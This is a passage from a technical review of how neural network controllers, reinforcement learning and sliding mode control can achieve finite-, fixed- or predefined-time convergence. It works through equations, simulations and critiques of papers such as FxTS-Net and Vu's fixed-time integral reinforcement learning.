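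| Ψ(e) | Convergence | From \|e\| = 1 | From \|e\| = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | exponential | never | never |
| e + sgn(e)\|e\|^r | finite-time | 1.39 s | 9.2 s |
| e + sgn(e)\|e\|^r + sgn(e)\|e\|^(1/r) | fixed-time | 1.26 s | 1.84 s |
| (1/r) sgn(e)\|e\|^(1−r) exp(\|e\|^r) | predefined-time | 0.63 s | 1.00 s |

The last function allows any deadline T_c, by setting γ = 1/T_c. But at |e| = 10,000 it requires the error to fall at a rate of about 5 × 10⁴⁵ per second, compared with 10⁸ for the fixed-time function. No motor could produce that rate, though it may be tolerable in a calculation.

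*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) notes that adaptive neural controllers mostly guarantee only that the error ends up bounded, and that finite-time stability requires extra assumptions or added robust terms. It also recommends the usual compromise of replacing the sign function with tanh to reduce chattering, the rapid switching that a discontinuous controller causes. But this makes the controller Lipschitz again, so it no longer reaches its target exactly in finite time. From x = 1, the law x′ = −sgn(x) reaches zero after exactly 1 second. Under x′ = −tanh(x/0.01), x is still 0.0048 at that moment and never reaches zero, although it is within a millionth of zero a tenth of a second later.

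### Clocks and delays

A controller can also use time. If the Lipschitz constant L(t) varies with time and the target remains an equilibrium, the lower bound becomes

|x(t)| ≥ |x(0)| exp(−∫L(s) ds), integrated from 0 to t.

Arrival at time T_p therefore requires L(t) to have an infinite integral up to T_p. A standard network with time as an extra input doesn't meet this condition, because its slope with respect to the state stays bounded. The prescribed-time law x′ = −kx/(T_p − t) meets it because its gain grows without limit as t approaches T_p. Polyakov and Krstic find the same structure, a linear feedback whose gain tends to infinity, throughout the time-dependent designs they review.

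In practice, the gain has to stop growing before T_p. With T_p = 1 second and k = 2, stopping its growth 0.01 seconds early limits the gain to 200 and leaves the state at a ten-thousandth of its starting value. A constant gain of 9.2 gets equally close in about the same time, but its initial action is 4.6 times as large.

Polyakov and Krstic construct a nonlinear feedback for linear systems that does not depend explicitly on time and reaches the target at exactly the chosen time T from every nonzero starting state. A feedback that depends only on the present state can't do this, because a state partway along a trajectory would need less than T to reach the target. The gain must also depend on the starting state. With one variable, for example, x′ = −c·sgn(x)|x|^(1/2) reaches the target at exactly T if the controller sets c = 2√|x(0)|/T at the start. This law still has an infinite slope at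 the target.

Delayed feedback needs neither an infinite gain nor a fractional power. *Prescribed-Time Newton Extremum Seeking using Delays and Time-Periodic Gains* (2025) illustrates the idea on x′ = u, and its simplest version is

u(t) = −K(t)·x(t − T),

where K is 0 for the first T seconds, 1/T for the next T seconds, and so on in alternation. During the first interval the state stays at x(0). During the second, the controller applies −x(0)/T, which removes exactly x(0) by time 2T. From then on the state is zero, and so is every delayed measurement that the controller uses. If a disturbance acts for a while and then stops, the state still arrives exactly, at a later multiple of 2T.

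As in the deadbeat example, the lower bound fails here because x′ depends on an old state. A ReLU network given the delayed measurement and the on-off signal could reproduce this controller exactly for states up to any fixed size. *Using artificial delays for prescribed/fixed-time static output feedback control of linear systems* (2026) extends this "act-and-wait" approach to linear systems where the controller measures only some of the state.

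### Extending a network from a sphere

Bhat and Bernstein's cart controller has a scaling symmetry. Multiplying the position by s^(3/2) and the velocity by s multiplies the action by s^(1/2), so the controller's values on the unit circle determine its values everywhere else. Polyakov (2023) builds this symmetry into a network architecture in *Homogeneous Artificial Neural Network*.

For a state x, the network first finds the number ρ for which undoing the scaling puts x on the unit sphere. For the cart, this is the solution of

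(x₁/ρ^(3/2))² + (x₂/ρ)² = 1.

It then feeds the rescaled state y = (x₁/ρ^(3/2), x₂/ρ) to an ordinary network N, and multiplies the result by a power of ρ:

output = ρ^ν · N(y), with ν = 1/2 for the cart.

In general, the scaling is a matrix exponential e^(sG), where every eigenvalue of G has a positive real part, and ν is the degree of the function to be learned. Polyakov proves that if N is within ε of that function on the sphere, the full network is within ερ^ν of it everywhere. An already trained network can serve as N if its training region contains the sphere.

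For the cart, an error of ε on the circle shrinks to ε/100 at ρ = 0.0001, whereas the error of an ordinary network can remain ε right up to the target.

This architecture also simplifies the stability proof. The cart and the network together form a homogeneous system of degree −1/2, whatever N has learned. By Bhat and Bernstein's theorem, such a system is finite-time stable if it is asymptotically stable, so the proof only has to establish asymptotic stability. *Finite-time Non-overshooting Leader-following Consensus Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states the theorem for the more general scalings that Polyakov uses.

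A verifier could even supply a number. Choose a Lyapunov function V that grows by s^m under the same scaling, and suppose a verifier proves that V′ ≤ −c wherever V = 1. Scaling then gives V′ ≤ −cV^(1−1/(2m)) at every other state, and so

T ≤ (2m/c)·V(0)^(1/(2m)).

The check covers a closed curve that stays away from the origin, so the verifier doesn't have to exclude a neighbourhood of the target. Like the theorem, the check works only if the system itself scales exactly.

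Polyakov's own examples approximate known functions and don't include a trained closed loop. One is the equation for the angular acceleration of a rotating rigid body, which takes three angular velocities and three torques. Doubling the velocities and quadrupling the torques quadruples the acceleration, so the degree is 2. Polyakov fitted an ordinary network of 500 sigmoid units to 20,000 measurements from a thin shell around the unit sphere and then converted it. The table gives the largest error among 20,000 random test points in each region:

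| Distance from the origin | Ordinary network | Converted, scaling known | Converted, degree estimated | Converted, scaling matrix estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.0864 | 0.0010 | 0.0134 | 0.0284 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 (training data) | 0.0110 | 0.0074 | 0.0082 | 0.0094 |
| 1.75 to 2 | 1.0409 | 0.0192 | 0.1160 | 0.3097 |

In the last two columns, Polyakov estimated the symmetry from the trained network. The estimated degree was 1.9647, and this small error made the result six times worse at the largest distances. The conversion still beat the ordinary network everywhere.

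The second example, which is closer to control, is a known homogeneous controller for linear systems that needs ρ at every instant. The processor normally finds ρ by solving an equation numerically. For a system with two state variables, an explicit formula for ρ had an error of about 0.007 on the unit sphere. Correcting the formula with a homogeneous network of 10 units reduced the error to 0.0034, and using 20 units reduced it to 0.00005. So with a small network, a processor too slow to solve the equation could still run this controller.

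### A fixed-time condition in the training loss

Another approach keeps a standard network and penalises it for converging too slowly. *FxTS-Net* (Luo, Zou and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a neural differential equation, h′ = f, in which a network f determines how a hidden state h changes from time 0 to time 1. A final layer then classifies an image from h(1). The system isn't a controller, but a controller could use the same training condition.

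For each training image, the method picks a target h* at which the final layer should give the correct class, and sets V = |h − h*|²/2. It then adds to the usual loss the amount by which the dynamics violate Polyakov's fixed-time condition,

max(0, V′ + α₁V^(1+1/μ) + α₂V^(1−1/μ)),

integrated along the trajectory. Their theorem states that if this added loss is exactly zero, then for almost every image h reaches h* within μπ/(2√(α₁α₂)) and stays there. The best-performing setting, μ = 2, α₁ = 10 and α₂ = 1, gives a bound of 0.993, just inside the available time.

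The paper also assumes that all its networks are Lipschitz, and the two assumptions conflict. If h stays at h*, then f must be zero there, so |V′| ≤ L|h − h*|² = 2LV. The condition requires V to fall at a speed of at least α₂V^(1−1/μ), which is possible only if

V ≥ (α₂/(2L))^μ.

With the best setting and L = 10, the condition must fail once h is within about 0.07 of h*. For dynamics that don't depend explicitly on time, the added loss can therefore be zero only if h starts at h*, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any other trajectory.

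Luo and colleagues do allow f to depend on time, which could in principle let h slow down and reach zero at a set time. For a standard network with time as an input, this doesn't work at the values they test, μ = 2 and μ = 3. If f is also Lipschitz in time, the distance left before the system arrives at time T is at most a constant times (T − t)². But the condition keeps that distance above a constant times (T − t)^(μ/2), which is larger near T for any μ below 4, so both bounds can't hold.

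The training algorithm makes a loss of zero even less likely. It finds the target h* by taking three gradient steps from h(1), where the trajectory ended, each two-thirds as long as h(1). Unless these steps cancel out, h* is some distance from h(1).

The added loss still helped as a training signal, although none of the results measures arrival at h*. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the error rate with it was 16.2 percent, against 17.6 percent for an ordinary neural differential equation and 17.5 percent for LyaNet, an earlier method that uses an exponential condition. On images altered by a standard adversarial attack, the rates were 37.4, 49.9 and 44.2 percent, respectively. In Luo and colleagues' plot of prediction loss against integration time for 1,000 images, the loss falls faster with their method than with the ordinary one.

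A Lipschitz network can satisfy a relaxed version of the condition, which Luo and colleagues use to study altered images. This version adds a constant δ to the permitted V′, and guarantees only that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target. With the best setting, even the linear system h′ = −10(h − h*) satisfies it with δ = 0.013 for any starting distance up to 2.7. Their formula then guarantees, for instance, that h comes within 0.037 of the target by time 1.01, although the linear system actually gets there by 0.43.

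## How can reinforcement learning be given a fixed or chosen convergence time?

*FxTS-Net* adds the fixed-time condition to a training loss, so the trained network can still violate it. Work in adaptive control instead builds the condition into the cost that the policy minimises and the rule that updates the critic. These methods usually learn while the controller is running the system, so they have two convergence times, and a bound on one doesn't bound the other. The learning time is how long the critic's weights take to get close to their ideal values, and the settling time is how long the state takes to reach the target.

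### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

These methods assume a system of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u. The drift f is the system's motion when the control input u is zero, and the matrix g describes the effect of the actuators. The policy minimises the undiscounted total of a running cost ℓ(x, u) over all future time.

Let V*(x) be the lowest total cost achievable from x. Under the optimal action, V* falls exactly as fast as the running cost accumulates, and under any other action it falls more slowly than that or rises. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

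min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + ∇V*(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u)] = 0.

The second term is the rate of change of V* under the action u. If ℓ = q(x) + uᵀRu, where R is a positive definite matrix, the minimum is at

u = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V*(x).

V* therefore determines the optimal policy, so an algorithm can learn the critic without a separate policy network. For x′ = u with cost x² + u², the solution is V* = x² and u = −x. Under this policy, the state decays exponentially toward zero but never reaches it, however quickly the critic converges.

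The critic is usually a weighted sum V̂(x) = Wᵀφ(x), where φ is a list of fixed functions of the state, such as squares and products, and W is a list of weights. Integral reinforcement learning trains it on measured trajectories. Under the optimal policy, the fall in V* over any T seconds equals the cost paid in that time:

V*(x(t)) − V*(x(t−T)) + ∫ℓ dt = 0, integrated from t−T to t.

Replacing V* with Wᵀφ turns this into a linear equation for W that doesn't contain f. Each stretch of trajectory gives one such equation, and training adjusts W to reduce the errors in all of them.

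### Starting from the decay

Inverse-optimal design works in the opposite direction. The designer first chooses a function V_d and the rate at which it should fall, for instance V_d′ = −d(x) with

d = k₁V_d^p + k₂V_d^q, 0 < p < 1 < q.

This is Polyakov's condition, so the choice already fixes a bound on the settling time. Next, the designer finds the smallest action, measured by uᵀRu, that produces exactly this decay:

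u_c = −((∇V_d·f + d)/D) · R⁻¹gᵀ∇V_d, where D = ∇V_dᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇V_d.

The last step is to construct a running cost for which u_c is optimal. Vu (2026), in *Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Inverse-Optimal Design*, derives long formulas for this cost, but they simplify to

ℓ(x, u) = (u − u_c)ᵀR(u − u_c) − V_d′,

where V_d′ is the rate of change of V_d under the action u. Along any trajectory that converges to the target, the last term adds up to V_d(x(0)). The total cost is therefore V_d(x(0)) plus the accumulated squared deviation from u_c, and the policy u = u_c minimises it.

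So u_c is optimal by construction, for a cost function designed around it, but that doesn't mean it saves energy. It can use more effort than the deadline requires, because it makes V_d fall at exactly the chosen rate, even where the system would converge faster by itself. At the state (1, 0, 0) of Vu's simulated system, the drift alone lowers V_d at 1.16 per second, while the chosen rate is 0.69. The "optimal" action there slows convergence by pushing the state away from the target with a force of 0.47. Requiring only V_d′ ≤ −d would give the same time bound with no action at that state.

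### A critic that learns in fixed time

Ordinary gradient descent on squared errors changes the weights in proportion to the errors, so the weights converge exponentially at best. In 2023 Kokolakis, Vamvoudakis and Haddad (2023), in *Reachability Analysis-based Safety-Critical Control using Online Fixed-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used a non-Lipschitz update instead. Vu's version of such an update is, in simplified notation,

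W′ = −a Σ Ω_j [η₁ sgn(e_j)|e_j|^γ₁ + η₂ sgn(e_j)|e_j|^γ₂], 0 < γ₁ < 1 < γ₂.

The index j runs over the stored stretches of trajectory and the current one. Ω_j is the change in φ over the stretch, rescaled and corrected for any test signal added to the action. e_j is the error of the corresponding equation, and a is an overall gain. If the equations are exact, e_j is the weight error multiplied by Ω_j, and the squared weight error satisfies Polyakov's two-power condition. The infinite slope at zero matters less here than in a controller, because no motor has to follow the weights.

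Stored data solve a different problem, which is how to determine the weights as the system settles. The trajectory has to vary enough to distinguish the effect of each weight, and adaptive control traditionally requires this variation to continue throughout learning, a condition called persistent excitation. But a working controller brings the state to rest, and new data then contain almost no information. For example, as x goes from 0.02 to 0.01, the feature x² changes by only 0.0003. Engineers can deliberately keep disturbing the system, but that prevents it from settling.

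Experience replay avoids this conflict by reusing old measurements. The stored data only have to satisfy

Σ Ω_jΩ_jᵀ ≥ λI for some λ > 0,

which means that any error in the weights shows up in at least one stored equation. Once the data meet this condition, they continue to meet it for as long as the algorithm keeps them, even if the system is standing still.

The size of λ determines the bound on the learning time. With M stored stretches, exact equations and the gains in Vu's simulation, it is

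18.5 · [(2λ)^(−7/8) + √M · (2λ)^(−3/2)] seconds.

The bound is "fixed-time" in that it doesn't depend on the initial weights. But it depends heavily on the data, and the designer doesn't know λ until the system has produced the data.

### From known to unknown dynamics

Kokolakis and colleagues address safety. Their critic learns which states are safe, meaning that no admissible controller could take the system from them into a forbidden set at a chosen instant. Fixed time here refers to the learning. A later paper by the same authors (*Automatica*, 2025) combines a critic that learns in predefined time with optimal stabilisation. According to Vu, its learning rule explicitly contains the system's equations, so it can't run if the drift is unknown.

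Niroomand, Kardehi Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-time reinforcement learning and optimal control design*, bound the learning time and the settling time separately. They bound the learning time with update laws based on zeroing neural networks, and the settling time with conditions on the cost function under which the optimal controller is fixed-time stable. They also show that adding a fixed-time stability constraint to the infinite-horizon problem solves the classical fixed-final-time optimal control problem. The classical problem's HJB equation changes with time, which makes it difficult or impossible to learn online. They tested the method on a simulated torsional pendulum.

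Three papers from October and November 2026 extend the approach to systems with an unknown drift f, which they write as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions. Integrating the equations of motion over a short interval and subtracting the known effect of the actuators gives a linear equation for the weights, which the algorithm solves by least squares. In two of the papers, the algorithm keeps refining the weights while the system runs. The resulting estimate replaces f in the formulas for u_c and the running cost, while the critic trains on measurements from the real system. Vu (2026) explains in *Predefined-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Inverse-Optimal Design* that the critic uses real measurements because a policy that solves the HJB equation of an estimated model need not be optimal for the real system.

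*Event-Triggered Practical Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Vu, Bach and Doan, 2026) presents a version in which the controller holds its action constant until a rule triggers an update, which reduces network traffic. Vu, Bach and Doan prove practical fixed-time stability and a positive minimum time between updates, so the controller cannot make infinitely many updates in a finite time.

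The critic contributes less to these controllers than their name suggests. Substituting the constructed cost into the formula for the learned policy gives

u = u_c + ½R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V_d − ∇V̂).

The controller already computes u_c as part of the running cost, and the critic only adds a correction to it. The correction vanishes when V̂ equals V_d, the function the designer wrote down at the start. Vu's proof treats the correction as a disturbance, in addition to the error in the estimated drift. By the same proof, applying u_c directly as soon as the drift estimate is ready would remove this disturbance and the whole learning time. The critic can still adapt the policy to what is optimal for the real system under the constructed cost, but this doesn't improve the guaranteed speed.

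### The two clocks in a simulation

Vu simulates a system with three state variables and three actuators. The chosen function is V_d = |x|²/2, with the decay

V_d′ = −0.8V_d^0.75 − 0.6V_d^1.5.

Polyakov's formula bounds the settling time of the reference policy u_c by 1/(0.8 × 0.25) + 1/(0.6 × 0.5), or 8.3 seconds. The formula of Aldana-López and colleagues gives the exact worst case, 6.7 seconds. The five simulated runs start between 0.6 and 2.2 from the target, and u_c would need 3.1 to 4.9 seconds to reach it if the drift estimate were perfect. The errors in the critic's nine weights take about 20 to 30 seconds to become small, so learning takes at least four times as long as the convergence it is meant to produce.

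The two processes overlap, however, and Vu notes that the state may approach the target while the critic is still learning. A one-variable version shows why. Take x′ = u with the same V_d and decay, R = 1, and a critic V̂ = wx² whose ideal weight is 0.5. For positive x, the learned policy gives

x′ = −0.476x^(1/2) − 0.212x² + (0.5 − w)x.

From x = 1, the state reaches zero in 3.8 seconds if w = 0.5. If the critic has learned nothing and w stays at 0, it still reaches zero, but in 7.9 seconds. Close to the target, the square-root term is larger than any linear term.

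Vu's theorem doesn't use this effect, because it bounds the errors in the drift and the critic by constants that hold throughout the operating region. It therefore proves only practical convergence, to a neighbourhood whose size depends on those constants. Under the paper's assumptions, the drift error shrinks at least in proportion to the distance from the target. The critic's error does too if its functions are squares, products and higher powers, as in the simulation. The fractional power then outweighs these errors near the target. Without disturbances or test signals, a state that gets close enough will reach the target exactly, even if the critic is somewhat wrong.

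The theorem's time bound is the sum of the learning time, the length T of one data window, and a bound on the remaining convergence time. The last term is longer than 8.3 seconds because the proof uses the integral of V_d over a sliding window instead of V_d itself. This raises the lower power from 0.75 to 0.875 and makes the last term at least 14 seconds if the operating region includes the farthest start.

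The learning part could be far longer. Vu doesn't report λ for this simulation, but the most informative data set in the predefined-time paper had λ = 0.18 with 9,701 stored stretches. With those values, the formula above gives 2.3 hours. The observed 20 to 30 seconds is consistent with such a bound but is only weak evidence for it, and Vu acknowledges that the plots don't verify the theoretical limit. The bound also excludes the time needed to collect data for estimating the drift.

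The simulation is favourable to the method in two other ways, which Vu also acknowledges. The six basis functions for the drift are the same six functions that make up the simulated drift, and the critic's functions can represent V_d exactly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method performs when its basis functions don't fit the system.

### A deadline for learning and convergence together

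In the predefined-time paper, Vu chooses a single deadline for the whole process and divides it among the stages. The simulations use the same system, with deadlines of 5 and 50 seconds.

| | 5 s deadline | 50 s deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Critic learning | 1.31 s | 13.5 s |
| Clearing old data from the window | 0.125 s | 0.15 s |
| Remaining convergence | 3.06 s | 31.4 s |
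| Settling time built into u_c | 0.98 s | 9.2 s |
| Critic gain after data collection | 2.7 × 10¹³ to 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁷ |

To guarantee convergence within 5 seconds, the reference policy has to be fast enough to converge in about one second. All five runs for each deadline converged well before it, and Vu describes the bound as conservative. In the simulations, this early convergence required large control actions at the start, which real actuators might not be able to supply.

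The critic gains are enormous because the data is collected in only half a second. The thousands of samples from that time are nearly alike, so λ is only 0.0000003 to 0.000003, and the gain has to compensate. With 5 seconds of data, λ rises to between 0.007 and 0.18. A more varied test signal would also raise λ, although Vu warns that aggressive test signals may violate safety or actuator limits.

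The published gains, though large, are about nine times too small to satisfy the theorem. They match its formula if the gain grows with the fourth root of the number of stored samples, but the proof requires the square root. With the square root, the largest gain for the 5-second deadline is 9 × 10¹⁵.

The theorem's final neighbourhood is also too large to be useful here. Its radius is at least √(2LT/v), where L bounds the rate of change of V over the operating region and v is 1/2 for V = |x|²/2. At the farthest starting point, 3.0 from the target, the reference policy for the 5-second deadline lowers V at a rate of 49 per second, so L must be at least 49. With T = 0.125, the radius is then at least 4.95, and all five runs start inside the neighbourhood they are supposed to reach. For the 50-second deadline, the radius is at least 1.77, and four of the five runs start inside it.

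A different last step in the proof would fix this. The theorem shows that by the deadline, the integral of V over the last T seconds is at most J. If V equals z now, then s seconds ago it was at least z − Ls. If z is at most LT, the integral is therefore at least z²/(2L), so z is at most √(2LJ). If z is larger than LT, the integral is at least zT/2, so z is at most 2J/T. Unlike the published radius, both bounds shrink to zero as J does.

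### What the assumptions exclude

The most restrictive assumption concerns the actuators. Vu assumes that gᵀ∇V_d is zero only at the target, because the formula for u_c divides by D, which is zero wherever gᵀ∇V_d is zero. For the frictionless cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂, gᵀ∇V_d is proportional to the slope of V_d with respect to x₂. At any fixed position near but not at the target, V_d has a minimum as the velocity varies, and the slope is zero at that minimum. No smooth V_d avoids this, so the method can't control the cart.

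The same argument applies to every mechanical system whose state contains both positions and velocities, such as a robot arm, drone or vehicle, because forces act directly only on the velocities. The problem doesn't arise in the simulations because each of the three state variables has its own actuator. Requiring V_d′ ≤ −d instead of V_d′ = −d would help, since the drift may already make V_d fall fast enough at the states where D is zero. But the designer would then need to choose a V_d for which this is true, and the drift is the unknown part of the system.

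The method also assumes that g is known exactly. Moderate errors in its size have a limited effect. If there is no drift and the actuators are 10 percent weaker than assumed, the reference policy takes about 11 percent longer. But an error in g also distorts the drift estimate, because the algorithm subtracts the assumed effect of the actuators from the measured motion.

Both of Vu's proofs also assume that the state stays inside a bounded region where the approximations hold, even while the critic is still wrong. In the third run of the fixed-time simulation, all nine critic weights start at −0.2 and the state starts 1.4 from the target. With those weights, the learned policy pushes the state outward from every direction, even if the drift estimate is perfect. If the weights stayed at those values, the state would escape to infinity in finite time. The weights changed quickly enough to prevent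 this in the simulation, but the theorem assumes the state stays bounded without proving it. In the predefined-time paper, Vu acknowledges that keeping the state inside the region may require a separate backup controller, and that the region that can be certified may be small. Vu sets the initial weights there by experience and notes that a poor choice can affect stability.

A less visible assumption is that the stored data satisfy the integral equation for V*. That equation holds for the optimal policy, but the algorithm records data under whatever policy it has at the time. In the one-variable example, suppose the critic starts with w = 0 and records a short stretch near x = 1. The recorded cost is that of a poor policy, so the weight that solves the stored equation is 1.17 instead of 0.5. Fresh data correct this quickly. A stretch recorded with w = 1.17 gives 0.66, and one recorded with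 w = 0.66 gives 0.52. But if the algorithm keeps replaying the first stretch, the weight keeps being pulled towards 1.17.

Vu handles this bias by assuming that the learned policy stays close to the optimal one while the algorithm collects data, which is partly what the theorem is meant to prove. The result that the weights converge to their exact values in fixed time requires the policy to have been optimal during data collection. Replay can substitute for persistent excitation only if the algorithm discards data recorded under poor policies or corrects that data for the policy that produced it.

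### A discrete-time alternative

Ali, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Safe reinforcement learning for fixed-time stability of a class of nonlinear systems*, obtain a fixed settling time by restricting which policies the algorithm may use, rather than by constructing a cost. Their systems evolve in discrete steps and have partly unknown dynamics. They model the unknown part with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a confidence range. A policy is acceptable only if, allowing for the confidence range, a Lyapunov function falls fast enough for fixed-time convergence.

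The algorithm starts with a set of states where a nominal controller passes this test. As it collects data, the confidence ranges narrow, more states pass, and the certified set grows. The policy then improves within the larger set. The reported simulations of an inverted pendulum and a vehicle's sideways motion show fixed-time convergence and a growing certified set.

This method imposes the settling-time condition on every policy during learning, so the guarantee doesn't require a critic to have converged. The guarantee holds with the probability that the true dynamics lie within the statistical model's confidence ranges. As with the deadbeat controller, exact arrival in discrete time requires an exact model, so if the model has any remaining uncertainty, the method can guarantee only that the state lands near the target.

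## Can a classical finite-time controller be added to a learned one?

A designer who does not want to rebuild a good policy around a new cost function can leave it unchanged and add a controller with a proved convergence time. Sliding mode control adds a corrective term to the learned action. An optimisation-based filter changes the learned action only when that action would violate a Lyapunov condition.

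### Forcing the state onto a surface

In sliding mode control, the designer first chooses a curve or surface in the state space, written s = 0, along which the system would move to the target in a satisfactory way. The controller then forces the state onto that surface. Take the frictionless cart with unit mass, and suppose that an unknown force d, never larger than D, also pushes it:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u + d.

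A simple choice is s = x₂ + λx₁ with λ > 0. Where s is zero, x₁′ = −λx₁, so the position decays exponentially. To get there, use

u = −λx₂ − (D + η) sgn(s), with η > 0.

Substituting gives s′ = d − (D + η) sgn(s). The term D outweighs the disturbance whatever it does, so |s|′ ≤ −η, and the state reaches the line within

|s(0)|/η seconds.

It then stays there because the control pushes it back from either side. The controller cancels d using only the limit D, without measuring d, but it causes chattering.

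The reaching time applies to s and not to the position, which still never reaches zero exactly.

### The terminal surface

Terminal sliding mode control bends the line so that the motion along it ends in finite time. The surface becomes

s = x₂ + β sgn(x₁)|x₁|^r, with β > 0 and 0 < r < 1.

Where s is zero, x₁′ = −β sgn(x₁)|x₁|^r, and a cart that joins the surface at position x₁ reaches the target after |x₁|^(1−r)/(β(1−r)) seconds. For a bound on the whole time, we also need to know how far the cart can drift before it joins. During the approach |x₁|′ ≤ |s|, and |s| falls by at least η per second, so |x₁| grows by at most s(0)²/(2η). Altogether,

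T ≤ |s(0)|/η + (|x₁(0)| + s(0)²/(2η))^(1−r) / (β(1−r)).

With r = 1/2, β = 1 and η = 1, a cart at rest at position 1 arrives within 3.45 seconds. The bound grows with the starting distance, so the stability is finite-time, not fixed-time.

The control force can become arbitrarily large. The derivative s′ now contains βr|x₁|^(r−1)x₂, which the controller has to cancel, and the power r − 1 is negative. If the cart passes position 0.0001 at speed 1, the cancelling force is 50, and at position 0.00000001 it is 5,000. This singularity occurs when the cart crosses x₁ = 0 before reaching the surface. *Optimal terminal sliding-mode control for second-order motion systems* (2020) explains that it doesn't occur during ideal sliding, where the velocity vanishes together with the position. The force on the surface stays bounded if r is at least 1/2.

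The nonsingular form describes the same curve with the power moved to the velocity:

s = x₁ + sgn(x₂)|x₂|^(1/r) / β^(1/r).

The derivative of s contains only positive powers. For r = 1/2 the controller can be as simple as u = −U sgn(s), which reaches the surface and stays on it if U > D + β²/2. The reaching-time formula |s(0)|/η no longer applies, because s changes at a rate proportional to the cart's speed. But a cart at rest away from the surface immediately accelerates, so it can't get stuck there.

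With this version, the cart arrives quickly using only a small force. For U = 1, D = 0.2 and β² = 1.5, a cart starting from rest at position 1 arrives after 2.27 seconds under the worst disturbance, which opposes the cart while it accelerates. Even without a disturbance, no controller limited to a force of 1 could get it there in less than 2 seconds.

### Where the time bound comes from in a hybrid

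The same argument works if part of the "disturbance" is the error of a neural network. Suppose that the policy's action differs by at most E from the action that would hold s constant in the absence of disturbances, and that a sliding term −K sgn(s) is added to it. Then |s|′ ≤ −(K − E − D), and the state reaches the surface within

|s(0)|/(K − E − D) seconds.

The learned policy affects the bound only through E, and a smaller error allows a smaller K or a shorter time. With K = 3, D = 0.5, E = 1.5 and |s(0)| = 2, the bound is 2 seconds. If the error can be as large as 2.4, the bound rises to 20 seconds. At 2.6 there is no bound, because the error and the disturbance together can push the state away from the surface faster than the sliding term pushes it back.

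Training doesn't provide a value for E. The designer can obtain one by capping the learned action, but K must then be large enough for the classical controller to override the learned one whenever their actions conflict.

### A learned action with a sliding correction

The policy supplies the main action in the design of Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*. They trained it with PPO to bring a simulated F-18 out of a spin by moving the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The total action is u = u_RL + ζu_SMC, where u_SMC is the sliding term and ζ sets its authority. Their stability condition is

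ζε > (limit on the learning error) + (limit on the disturbance),

where ε is the constant part of the sliding gain. Under this condition their inequality implies that s reaches zero in finite time, by the argument above, although the theorem itself claims only asymptotic convergence.

Sayyed and Sinha bound the learning error by adding the largest possible learned action to the largest ideal one. This bound is safe but requires large control actions. If the policy can command full deflection, the sliding term would have to command more than that, and the equations in the proof don't include the actuator limits. The control law they write out for the hybrid also omits ε, leaving only a term K|s|^(1/2), which becomes too weak near the sliding surface to overcome the errors.

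Even with s at zero, the aircraft wouldn't reach its target attitude in finite time. The surface is linear in the tracking error, its rate and its integral, so the error decays exponentially along it.

The guarantee also doesn't apply near the target. The controller sets ζ to 1 when the angle of attack, sideslip or bank angle is more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) from its target, and to 0 once the errors are small again. When ζ = 0, the stability condition can't hold and the policy acts alone. Sayyed and Sinha rely on the observation that the learning error near the target stayed within its limit during training.

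In 1,000 simulated runs from random initial conditions, the middle half of the trajectories came close to the target well before 10 seconds. The final error in angle of attack was mostly within half a degree, far inside the zone where only the policy acts, so the accuracy is evidence about the policy and not the sliding term.

In the spin recovery test, the policy alone recovered fastest, the hybrid took almost exactly as long, and sliding mode control alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer. The hybrid's benefit was smoother control, since the policy alone moved the control surfaces rapidly back and forth. The sliding term helped more with a policy trained for 10 million steps instead of 120 million, reducing overshoot and stopping a persistent yawing motion. Sayyed and Sinha trained the full policy only once. They also point out that the policy alone had no safety filter, so the comparison partly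 measures the effect of that filter.

In an earlier hardware test, *Concertorl* by Zhang, Song and colleagues interleaves a classical controller with a learned one over time instead of adding their outputs. The test rig has two motor-driven wings, one behind the other. In the first 500 steps, the combination performed nearly ten times better than the standard algorithms SAC, PPO and TD3. This shows better performance during learning but does not establish a bound on settling time.

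### Learning the mismatch

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Sliding Mode Control Design for Partially-known Nonlinear Systems* (Mosharafian, Afzali and colleagues, 2022) starts from a sliding mode controller for a simplified model. A network then learns a correction −r − μ sgn(σ), where σ measures how far the real system is from the model's trajectory. The term r should cancel the mismatch between the model and the real system, and μ should drive the remaining difference to zero.

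They show that with the right r and μ, σ reaches zero in finite time. But their formulas for these values contain the unknown parts of the dynamics, so the result describes what the network should learn but doesn't guarantee that it has learned it. The network can also output any μ between −1 and 1, because the design doesn't assume we know which direction the actuator pushes. A μ with the wrong sign drives the system away from the surface.

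The test system was a weight on a spring with a damper. The model had the wrong mass and stiffness, and it treated the nonlinear spring and damper as linear. After about 175 training episodes of 7 seconds each, the system followed a sine wave closely, even from a starting state it hadn't seen in training. The switching term in this example can overcome a remaining mismatch of at most 1.25 in acceleration, but the training doesn't check that the mismatch stays within this limit.

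An actor-critic loop can also adjust a terminal sliding mode controller while it runs. In 2021 simulations of robots with uncertain dynamics, this made the controller more robust both during the approach to the sliding surface and near the target. The settling time could be calculated, but the calculation relied on the sliding mode controller, not the learned part.

### Learning the gains

If the network only tunes gains, the bound is easier to keep, because a designer can simply forbid gains that are too low. Mirzaee and Kazemi (2024), in *Adaptive Terminal Sliding Mode Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Force Control*, simulate a robotic exoskeleton with five joints that should move with the wearer's arm without exerting any force on it. PPO trains a recurrent network to choose the gains K₁, K₂ and K₃ in the switching term

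K₁ sgn(s) + K₂|s|^(1/2) sgn(s) + (K₃^|s| − 1).

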